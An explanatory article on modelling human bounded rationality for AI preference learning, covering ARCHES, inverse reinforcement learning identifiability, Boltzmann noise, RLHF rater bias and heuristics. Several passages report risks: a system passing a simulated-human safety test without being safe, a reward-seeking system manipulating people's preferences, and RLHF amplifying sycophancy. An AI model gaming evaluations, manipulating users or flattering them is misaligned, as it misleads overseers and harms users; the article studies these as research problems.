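# Predictive models of human bounded rationality for AI systems

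## Why an AI system needs a model of human error

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of time, information, memory and computation. The idea comes from Herbert Simon. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) summarises his argument that one can judge how rational a decision is only against the constraints the decision-maker faced. A predictive model of bounded rationality forecasts what a limited decision-maker will do, including the mistakes it will make. AI researchers need such models because many AI systems learn what people want from records of what people do. Those records contain mistakes, and a system that doesn't model these mistakes will treat them as evidence of what people want.

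*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) illustrates the problem with two law students who fail the same final examination. One has a poor memory and reads slowly, so most of us would attribute the failure to lack of ability. The other has a prodigious memory and reads fast, so we start to suspect that they did not much care about passing. The behaviour is the same, but our conclusions differ because we hold different beliefs about what each student could have done. Ability also matters when intentions are not in doubt. A client who completely trusts an attorney's intentions, but knows that the attorney barely got through law school, may still want someone else for a serious lawsuit.

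### What Direction 5 asks for

ARCHES surveys 29 lines of technical research that might lower the risk of AI causing human extinction. Direction 5, "Predictive models of bounded rationality", aims to predict from a system's computing resources which decisions are too hard for it to get right and which are easy enough. In practice, this means finding an upper bound on what the system can do with those resources and a lower bound that it can at least reach. Finding a lower bound requires knowing more than the system's resources, since a powerful computer may be running a bad program.

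This research direction covers machines as well as people. People have to allow for the limits of AI systems, and AI systems have to allow for the limits of people and of one another. Critch and Krueger place it under "single/single comprehension", their heading for work that helps one human understand one AI system, but most of its value lies in how it would help other research directions.

The closest of these is Direction 6, preference learning, where an AI system has to infer a person's preferences from their words and actions. To do so, it must attribute some of the person's failures to cognitive limits. Critch and Krueger suggest deriving some of those limits from resource bounds on the human brain or, better, on the specific mental routines a task requires, if cognitive science can identify those routines.

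Direction 8 in ARCHES, human cognitive models, adds detail about attention, memory, planning and language. In its example, the head of a law firm skims a long email in a busy week and misses the last line, in which a company she has long wanted as a client asks whether she would take it on. She replies "Thanks for the update." Her assistant knows what she wants and how her attention works, and asks her to read the email again. An assistant who knew nothing about attention could easily have taken the reply for a polite refusal. Critch and Krueger describe the general task as inverting the mapping from preferences to behaviour. Because beliefs, memory and motor control also shape behaviour, any uncertainty about them becomes uncertainty about the preferences.

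Human oversight of AI depends on the same knowledge. Direction 17 concerns AI systems that learn under human supervision, which has to be strong enough that the system cannot exploit loopholes in the supervisor's judgement. Deciding how strong the supervision must be would require a lower bound on the supervisor's abilities and an upper bound on the system's. Critch and Krueger see similar uses for this knowledge in estimating whether a group of hackers has the resources to re-train or compromise a powerful system, and in deciding how much computing power to allow AI systems that work among people.

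Critch and Krueger also list ways in which success could do harm. Under Direction 5, they worry that a working theory would speed up the whole field of machine learning, because researchers could skip any experiment whose result it already predicted, and it might inspire more efficient learning algorithms. They do not know whether that would raise or lower the risk. They raise two sharper worries under Direction 8. The first is that a detailed model of how people think could be used to manipulate them, and social media companies already use models of their users to keep them engaged. The second is that if an independent institute tests new AI systems against simulated people, a developer with the same simulation could build a system that passes the test without being safe, much as a student who has seen the exam questions can pass without learning the rest of the course. Critch and Krueger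 therefore want care over how and when such models are shared, which is hard to reconcile with using them for preference learning, where every developer would want the best one available.

### The missing theory of limited reasoning

Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that no satisfactory axioms existed for rational thinking under computational limits. Ordinary probability theory does not provide them, because obeying its laws takes computation. For instance, it requires two logically equivalent statements to have the same probability, but proving them equivalent can take a great deal of work, and a reasoner who has not done that work will break the rule. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald called revising the axioms an open philosophical problem. Many later attempts avoided the problem by treating an unfinished calculation as if it were a coin toss.

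The most developed candidate in 2020 was the logical inductor, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) defines by analogy with a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a finite sum can make unlimited profits against its prices. Many properties follow from this condition. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular late digit is a 7, without treating the digit as random.

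The theory, however, lacks what is most needed to predict when a limited mind will fail. Critch and Krueger point out that it gives no upper bounds on a bounded reasoner's capabilities and no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need. Part of that gap is permanent. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function can predict how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a given theorem, since such a function would let a computer decide whether any statement is provable, which is impossible. They also concede that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and makes no decisions, not even about what to reason about next.

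*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends earlier theory from beliefs to choices, but it still does not describe human limits. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions and has a set of hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a predicted reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to earn, the agent must keep testing it, and may continue to reject it only if the rewards fall further and further short of the predictions. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to some remote binary digit of π. Classical decision theory requires it to calculate the digit. An agent that meets the new criterion learns to take the 0.6, provided it cannot predict the digits. But it learns this only in the limit, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that a theory of the best use of a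 fixed budget, such as ten hours on a given computer, "cannot exist". They add that human limits differ from the ones they study, since most people find it hard to divide 1 by 17.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) proved a related result in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, that no computable probability function over the sentences of arithmetic can assign probability 1 to everything provable. At best, a computer can approach such a function step by step, with no indication of how far it still has to go. They consider it an open question how to define a computable function that learns logic as it goes along. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists logical induction as one of several alternative frameworks for machine intelligence, alongside an approach that uses ideas from thermodynamics to describe the best decisions under limits on information processing.

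The lack of axioms may matter less for predicting people than for the theory of ideal reasoners. An observer can predict without them that a busy reader will miss the last line of an email. The obstacle to predicting people is a problem of inference that would remain even if the observer had unlimited computing power and a complete record of the person's behavior.

### Rewards, policies and planners

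Suppose a person always takes the left of two boxes. A reward function, *R*, represents what the person wants by giving a number to each state or action, such as 1 for taking the left box and 0 for taking the right. A policy, π, is a rule for what the person does in each situation, here "take the left box", and it is the part an observer can see. The planner, *p*, turns the reward function into the policy, so *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains every bias and limit the person has.

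Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to infer the reward function *R* from the observed behaviour of a person, called the demonstrator. An AI system that knows *R* can do better than the demonstrator and apply what it has learned in new situations. If it only copied the demonstrator's policy, it would copy the errors too, and it would have little basis for choosing if the boxes changed places.

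IRL methods usually fix the planner in advance by assuming that people choose optimally, or do so with some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. At least three accounts perfectly fit the behavior of the person with the boxes.

| Account of the person | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
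|---|---|---|---|
| Wants left and plans well | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Wants right and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing and always goes left | 0 | 0 | Picks left whatever the rewards |

All three accounts predict the same choice every time, but they call for different help. An assistant that believed the account in the top row would hand over the left box. If it believed the perverse account, it would hand over the right box, and if it believed the last, it would have no reason to do anything. More generally, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call the proof trivial, but the result means that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

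### Why more observation does not help

Watching the person for longer does not show which of the three accounts is right. The observer could swap the boxes, paint one red, and put money in the other in full view. Each new choice would tell the observer more about the policy, but all three accounts can be extended to fit it. The planner that wants nothing now follows a longer rule, and if a reward function explains the new choices under good planning, its negative explains them under perverse planning. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly from the start. It can therefore already predict everything the person will do, and would learn nothing from watching further.

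Researchers already knew of milder problems of identifiability, that is, of whether even unlimited data could single out the true reward function. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but this ambiguity does no harm because the order of preference stays the same. Others disappear once the observer has seen a perfectly rational agent act in enough different environments. The ambiguity about planners does not disappear. Put in terms of probability, to judge how well a reward function *R* explains a policy, the observer has to average over planners:

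P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*), summed over all planners *p*.

The term P(*p*) is the probability of each planner before any observation, and no amount of data about π can determine it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

Looking inside a person's head might reveal more about their aims than behaviour alone. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is stronger. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, reading the code could show whether she looks at the cards or at Bob, but only if the variable labelled "cards" actually stands for cards. Establishing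 what a brain's internal signals stand for also requires assumptions.

### What the regret bound means

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly an AI system could do by acting on a mistaken guess. They measure this by regret, the gap between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the chosen policy earns. Adapting a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals, they show that whatever policy the system adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the highest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Since behaviour has not ruled out any reward function, that one may be the true one.

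The two boxes illustrate the bound. Suppose each box is worth between −1 and 1, and an assistant chooses one for the person. The worst outcome is picking a box worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a regret of 2. An assistant that always picks left risks this outcome. One that tosses a fair coin would get 0 on average in the same case, a regret of 1, and no other rule has a better worst case. So an assistant that makes no assumptions about planners can't guarantee a better result than a coin toss, however long it watches the person. The bound describes only the worst case, and the assistant may do better.

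### Why simplicity does not help either

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest theory fails here. They measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory.

Applying a planner to a reward function that together fit the behaviour reproduces the policy, so the policy cannot be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A few lines of code can also turn the policy back into a pair: the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the highest reward. This pair, the top row of the table, looks sensible for a single choice between boxes. Applied to a whole life, it makes the person a flawless planner who intended every slip, so that the student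 with the poor memory wanted to fail. The account on which the person wants nothing is just as simple, and the complexity of both is within a small constant of that of the simplest possible pair. The perverse account requires little more than two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. The same change works on any pair, so if a sensible account of a person exists, its exact opposite is about equally simple.

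Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because complexity depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding a maximum take short programs, though how short is a matter of judgement. In an appendix, they argue that simplicity still does not single out the true pair when complexity includes a program's running time as well as its length. Rohin Shah, in a note to a shorter statement of the argument by Armstrong, finds the proof suggestive but cautions that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the complexity penalties that machine learning engineers use in practice.

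It is only a conjecture that the sensible account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. The evidence for it is that a sensible account has to contain many numbers describing human bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. This shows that the sensible account is complex, but the policy comes out of the same brain and is complex too. If people work by something like a reward and a planner, the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The argument may also prove too much, since a physicist could similarly move the whole history of the universe into its initial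 conditions and leave the laws empty, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics. The result about minus signs is unaffected by this objection, because it doesn't depend on how complex the sensible account is. At best a few symbols would separate a person's wishes from their opposite, and the choice of language could make either one simpler to describe.

### Where the assumption has to come from

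The same ambiguity makes manipulation hard to identify. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider intervenes, then presses another. The outsider may have coerced the agent, freed it from an unwanted constraint, or changed what gives it pleasure, and even the agent's complete algorithm is consistent with all three explanations. If an AI system shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from the sales that they love the product, its conclusion is only one possible explanation, and the one most favorable to the system. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system rewarded for satisfying preferences can get more reward by replacing a person's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

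Yet people often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs that did not come from observation alone. These beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, are about which wishes are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Someone has to give an AI system such assumptions.

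Even a correct model of human error is not always enough for an AI system to infer what a person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied demonstrators who do not discount the future at a constant rate. Behavioural research suggests that people discount this way, giving extra weight to immediate outcomes. The paper shows that even when an observer knows how such a person discounts, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough of the reward function to identify the best policy for them.

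Researchers hold three main views on where the assumption about human error should come from. The first treats error as random noise. In the Boltzmann model, for example, people sometimes choose worse options but choose better ones more often. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a similar model in which people state the wrong preference with some probability. The second view is that the assumption should come from psychology and include known limits such as forgetting and short foresight, which resource-rational analysis explains as the best use of scarce mental resources. The third is that the system should learn how people err from data, with an added assumption, such as that people are close to rational, to settle what the data cannot.

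## Treating human mistakes as random noise

The Boltzmann model, the usual way of treating error as noise, makes small mistakes more common than large ones. Its formula is:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses completely at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. In a task with several steps, the value of an action includes the rewards it makes possible later.

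If one option is worth 1 and another is worth 0, a person with β = 2 picks the better one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. With β = 0.5, they pick it 62% of the time. An observer who assumes a value for β can infer how much more a person values one option from how often they choose it, because the natural logarithm of the odds between two options equals β times the difference in their values. If someone picks an option 88% of the time and β is 2, they must value it 1 more than the alternative.

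Treating mistakes as random noise is a normative assumption of the sort that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows is needed. It rules out the perverse planner, since a Boltzmann planner is always more likely to choose the better option. The inference goes wrong when a person usually chooses the worse one. For example, someone may want to save money by cooking but come home tired and order a takeaway on 8 evenings out of 10. The odds are 4 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so at β = 1 an observer concludes that this person values takeaways 1.39 more than cooking. A different β changes the size of the gap (it is 0.69 at β = 2) but not its direction, and another year of the same behaviour would only make the observer more confident that the person prefers takeaways.

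### Fitting β to the feedback

Even so, the noise model is useful because it has only one adjustable number, β, needs no catalogue of human biases, and fits many kinds of feedback. It treats a demonstration as a series of choices among actions, a comparison as a choice between two courses of action, and pressing a robot's emergency stop as a choice among moments to halt. Developers have often left β at 1 for all of these, even though it is usually easier to say which of two routes is better than to steer a robot along the best one. An earlier study, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), tested whether it helps to measure β separately for each kind of feedback.

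Most of the experiments used simulated people on grids of coloured squares, where the colours carried rewards. In a calibration stage, the system gave a person four known reward functions to pursue and found the β that best explained five responses to each. It then inferred an unknown reward function from five further responses. When the simulated people erred often, using the β from calibration led to much lower regret than using the default of 1, and did about as well as using the true β.

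Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If one option is worth 1 more than another, a person with β = 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time, while one with β = 5 does so less than 1% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 5 will therefore treat a single slip as strong evidence that the worse option is the better one. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side.

The simulations also included people with biases that no value of β describes. Fitting β still helped with people who were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moments, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. The fitted model often did much worse than one given the exact bias. When people were extremely short-sighted, almost every reward function explained their behaviour equally well.

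Seven real people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, using controls designed to make demonstrating difficult. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. A sample of seven is weak evidence about people in general. The calibration stage also avoids the identifiability problem by telling people which reward function to pursue, so it works only if they err in the same way when pursuing their own goals.

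### Which mismatches do no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly how far a person may depart from a model before an observer who relies on it goes wrong. They assume unlimited data and ask whether the learned reward function has the same best policies as the true one. For the Boltzmann model, it does if, in every situation, the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. The mistakes need not follow the Boltzmann formula. For example, the person could choose the best option 40% of the time and split the other 60% unevenly among three worse options, as long as they choose each of those less often than the best one. The observer goes wrong if the person chooses a worse option most often, as the takeaway buyer does. A model that assumes people are perfectly optimal is not robust to any misspecification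 at all.

A stricter test is whether the learned reward function ranks all policies correctly, which matters if the best policy is out of reach and a system has to choose among the rest. A wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that is guaranteed to preserve this ranking, because it multiplies every inferred difference in value by the same amount. Overestimating β still caused harm in Ghosal and colleagues' system, which had only five responses to learn from and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate reward functions. It could not simply rescale the rewards, and it drew strong conclusions from a few mistakes.

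None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate. Suppose a person discounts at 0.9, so that a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value now, and they receive a bonus of 9 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. For this person the bonus and penalty cancel out, so they behave the same with or without them, and an observer learns the same reward function in either case. At a discount rate of 0.5, the penalty counts for only 5, so entering the room is worth 4. An observer who assumes 0.5 should therefore recommend different behaviour with and without the bonus and penalty, but the single reward function they learned can't be right for both cases.

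The same problem arises with the environment's dynamics, or what each action leads to. If an observer wrongly believes that a door is unlocked, a person who walks round the building seems to enjoy the walk. Both results require the best policies to match exactly. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in these assumptions to do little damage, though they did not prove it there. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), adds measures of how far apart two reward functions are. They regard some misspecification as unavoidable outside very narrow domains. They write that the problem might be practically insurmountable if slight errors in the model of the person could cause large errors in the reward function.

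### Limits on error instead of a noise formula

An observer can also do without a formula for how people err. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) need only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward. They keep the reward functions under which every demonstrator's shortfall stays within its limit. These functions form the feasible reward set. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

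This changes what an observer can learn from people who each know a little. In a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the rest. A standard noise-based method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do most often, so it treated their common ignorance as a preference. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward function. With the noise-based method, this shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 with one demonstrator to 0.550 with twenty. With the feasible set, it fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The feasible set had a similar advantage when a small language model learned to use five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each knew only one. Its learned scores favoured a correct answer over a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, against 32% for the noise-based method.

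The demonstrators don't have to be close to optimal, but someone has to supply limits on how far they fall short. A limit that is too tight excludes the true reward function, and one that is too loose excludes very little. If cooking and takeaways differ in value by at most 1, a person who chooses the worse one 8 times in 10 loses at most 0.8 per evening on average. A limit of 0.8 therefore leaves both orderings in the set of possible reward functions, so the observer learns nothing about which the person prefers, though this is better than learning the opposite of the truth. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them. They also need a way to choose within the set, because a reward function that values everything equally is never excluded. They choose the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known or assumed to be worse.

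### Human ratings of AI outputs

Much chatbot training also treats human mistakes as random noise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. Developers train a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. They usually convert the scores into choice probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β fixed at 1.

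Pooling judgements reduces errors when raters are usually right and their mistakes are independent. When three such raters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and a thousand such raters would do no better. If a common bias makes each of three raters wrong 80% of the time on some topic, and their errors are otherwise independent, taking a majority raises the error rate to 89.6%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgements in one direction, but it offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no measurements.

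Other researchers have measured errors that people share, and a liking for agreement is among the clearest. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the answers of a sycophantic AI, one that tells users what they want to hear, 9% higher in quality and trusted the AI more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI persona lower on respect than an ordinary one or either of two sycophantic ones. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirmative but fell once responses became openly sycophantic, so raters who would reject obvious flattery may still reward mild flattery.

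Raters also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the scores that individual raters gave to very similar items in two datasets. In one, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale for more than half of the similar pairs they saw. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Random noise could also produce this pattern. But in the other dataset, where raters judged how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average, a leniency that pooling ratings would not cancel. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This does not show that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces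 better reward models.

Some of these preferences may be very shallow. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then sometimes showed them the rejected answer as though they had picked it. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 trials, and some explained what made the rejected answer good. Since nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work, this doesn't show that the recorded choices are wrong. Wu also found that swapping 10% of training labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which developers might easily miss. Swapping 30% did far more damage when the swaps fell on close calls than on clear cases, so it matters where raters err as well as how often.

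### From biased ratings to biased models

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced how raters' preference for agreement passes to a chatbot. They compared answers that agree with a user's false belief with answers that correct it. If raters favour agreement on average, measured in log-odds, and the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices, the reward model gives agreeing answers higher average scores. They proved that training lightly on those scores then makes the chatbot agree more often. When they tested public reward models on prompts containing false beliefs, agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger pool increased agreement on those prompts and correction on the rest.

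Reward models can also magnify a slight preference among raters or acquire one that raters lack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined data used to train several reward models. When only one of two answers used formatting such as lists, raters chose the formatted one 65.5% of the time. In controlled tests, the reward models preferred the formatted version 89.5% of the time. People in those tests mostly liked the formatting too, so that preference may be genuine. They liked jargon and vague claims much less, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on these more than half the time.

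A reward model can get the ranking wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that a near-even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few raters notice. Suppose answer A is best, B is second and C is worst. B's advantage over C is obvious, so 70% of raters prefer B to C. A's merits are subtle, so only 52% prefer A to B and 52% prefer A to C. If raters compare each pair 100 times, A wins 104 comparisons and B wins 118. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first.

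Xing studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, and found preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce. Sampling error alone would not explain this pattern. Differences in taste among voters could produce it, so the votes do not prove that limited attention is the cause.

Defenders of the standard approach can reply that richer noise models, with separate settings for each rater and each item, would account for these errors. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that a rater with no opinion and a rater swayed by wording need different remedies. Xing's objection is more basic. A rater's choices depend on the difference in value multiplied by the attention paid to it, plus any default leaning. Developers cannot separate these three factors from choices alone, whatever method they use, so the identifiability problem also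 arises at the scale of a single comparison.

### Designing the rating process

Developers can instead change how they collect judgements. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error as a problem of mechanism design, meaning how to arrange the rating process so that flawed judges still produce good models. The institute asks whether it would help to give more weight to confident ratings, pool several people's ratings, let raters discuss a case first, or give them more time even if that means fewer ratings. It also asks how raters should use AI assistants, since people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

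These are open questions, and the remedies suit different errors. Pooling judgements helps with independent mistakes. Weighting by confidence helps with shared mistakes only if raters are less sure when they are wrong. Discussion could either correct a shared mistake or spread it. Xing's analysis of a separate experiment on visual judgements suggests that response times could also help, because they gave information about the size of a difference that single choices did not.

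The wording of the question matters too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers reworded the question to bring people's answers closer to the model that the learning system assumed. For one such model, the system then learned a reward function that led to near-optimal behaviour more often, but for another, the new wording helped only with larger datasets.

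In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues set four questions for a 2026 workshop, one of which is what human feedback measures. They list several known distortions: an irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer, seeing a number beforehand can shift people's estimates towards it, and people often stop looking once they find something good enough. Psychologists have studied such effects for decades, but the organisers say that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text, which most chatbot raters are asked to make.

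## Building known cognitive limits into the model

The Boltzmann model is wrong about the person who means to cook but orders a takeaway on 8 evenings out of 10. Psychologists have a more specific explanation, which is that many people discount the future hyperbolically. A short delay takes away much of a reward's value, and each further day takes away less. In the usual formula, a reward worth *r* now is worth *r*/(1 + *kt*) after a delay of *t* days, where *k* measures impatience.

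Suppose *k* is 1 and a person can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow. The 15 counts for only 7.5, so they take the 10. When the same rewards are ten and eleven days away, they count for 0.91 and 1.25, so the person prefers to wait for the 15. Their preference reverses as the date approaches, so they can sincerely plan to cook next week and still order in when the evening comes. Someone who discounts at a constant rate never reverses their preference this way.

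An observer that knows about this bias can interpret the takeaways differently. If a takeaway is worth 10 tonight and the benefits of cooking arrive tomorrow, ordering in shows only that those benefits are worth less than 20, which could still be more than the takeaway is worth. If the person also chose to cook when deciding ten days ahead, the benefits must be worth more than about 10.9. Real cases are rarely this simple. Even an observer that knows exactly how a person discounts faces the limit that Skalse and Abate proved.

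### Thinking as a cost

Psychologists have named dozens of biases, but a list of names gives little help with a new task, where nobody knows which of them will appear. Resource-rational analysis tries to derive biases from a single principle. It assumes that people use the mental strategy, or heuristic, that does best once the cost of thinking has come off. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives a formula for the value of a heuristic *h*:

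value of *h* = E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources *h* uses]

E stands for the expected, or average, amount. The resource-rational heuristic is the one with the highest value among those the person's brain can carry out.

Someone booking a hotel from a list of 40 could compare them all and find a room worth 10, but the mental effort would take away 5, for a net value of 5. Booking the first acceptable room gets one worth 8 with an effort of 1, for a net value of 7, so this person should stop early. An observer who ignored the effort of comparing would conclude that the person dislikes the better hotels further down the list. The theory also predicts that the person will compare every hotel when a longer stay makes each room worth ten times as much, because doing so then nets 95, against 79 for stopping early.

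*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) recommends that engineers build known cognitive limits into their models because the resulting predictions should carry over to new tasks. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that recent proposals for AI alignment use this approach, since AI systems have to serve people with limited abilities and possibly inconsistent preferences.

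One objection is that finding the best heuristic looks harder than making the original choice. Proponents reply that people rarely have to find it themselves, because evolution and experience have already supplied most of the heuristics they need. On this view, a person booking a hotel just applies a familiar rule.

### Heuristics without optimisation

A rival school accepts that people use heuristics but denies that these are solutions to an optimisation problem. In *The rationality wars*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) complains that economists redefined Simon's term "bounded rationality" as optimisation under constraints, while bias researchers redefined it as irrationality. Simon had compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, which have to be studied together. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Bounding rationality to the world*, present the fit between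 mind and environment as an alternative to both later meanings.

Gigerenzer mainly argues that optimisation is often impossible. A company launching a new product cannot list everything that might happen, so it cannot calculate expected utilities. A chess player knows every rule, but neither people nor computers can work out the best move. In such cases, a simple rule that ignores most of the information may do better than an elaborate calculation. Gigerenzer adds that many supposed biases work well outside the laboratory and that some may not exist. His group repeated a famous experiment on how people judge the frequency of letters and found no systematic bias. He describes himself as a contestant in this dispute.

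For preference learning, the dispute affects what an observer can infer from a choice. If someone always books the cheapest hotel with a rating above 8, the distance to the beach has no influence on the booking, however much they care about it. An observer who assumes that they weighed every feature, even if doing so took effort, will infer that they don't mind a long walk.

Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, side with Gigerenzer and build a household assistant on simple heuristics. If a user often eats oranges in the afternoon and asks for a snack when there are none, the assistant can offer apples instead of chips. It outperformed assistants based on large language models at identifying which object a simulated user meant. But the assistant uses these heuristics for its own reasoning, so its success is not evidence about how people choose.

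The two schools are closer than they appear. Simon's rule of taking the first option that is good enough is the optimal strategy for some searches in which gathering information takes time or other resources. Both schools also have difficulty explaining how people find good strategies. According to some analyses, fitting a set of heuristics to an environment can itself require an astronomical amount of computation.

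### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much an observer gains by modelling a bias correctly and loses by ignoring it. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines how valuable it is for a perfect planner to be in a situation *s*:

V(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [*r* + γV(*s′*)], summed over next situations *s′*

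P is the probability that action *a* leads to situation *s′*, *r* is the immediate reward, and γ is the weight on later rewards. A planner starts with a guess at V and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues produced eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing one part at a time.

| Part of the equation | What the simulated person does | Bias |
|---|---|---|
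| max | Usually but not always picks the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| P | Treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
| P | Overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
| *r* | Feels large gains and losses less than in proportion, and can weigh losses more heavily | Loss aversion |
| *r* + γV | Cares mainly about the most intense moment | Neglect of duration |
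| γ | Gives later rewards too little weight | Short-sighted discounting |
| Number of repetitions | Looks only *h* steps ahead | Short planning horizon |
| γ | Divides by 1 + *k*V instead of multiplying V by γ | Hyperbolic discounting |

All the demonstrators were simulated. Chan and colleagues could not assign a bias to a real person, since people have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists have yet to discover. They also could not have checked their results against a real person's true reward function. To learn that function, they would have had to assume how the person errs, and a wrong assumption would have made the function they were checking against wrong too. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this second problem by telling people which rewards to pursue, but they could not choose those people's biases.

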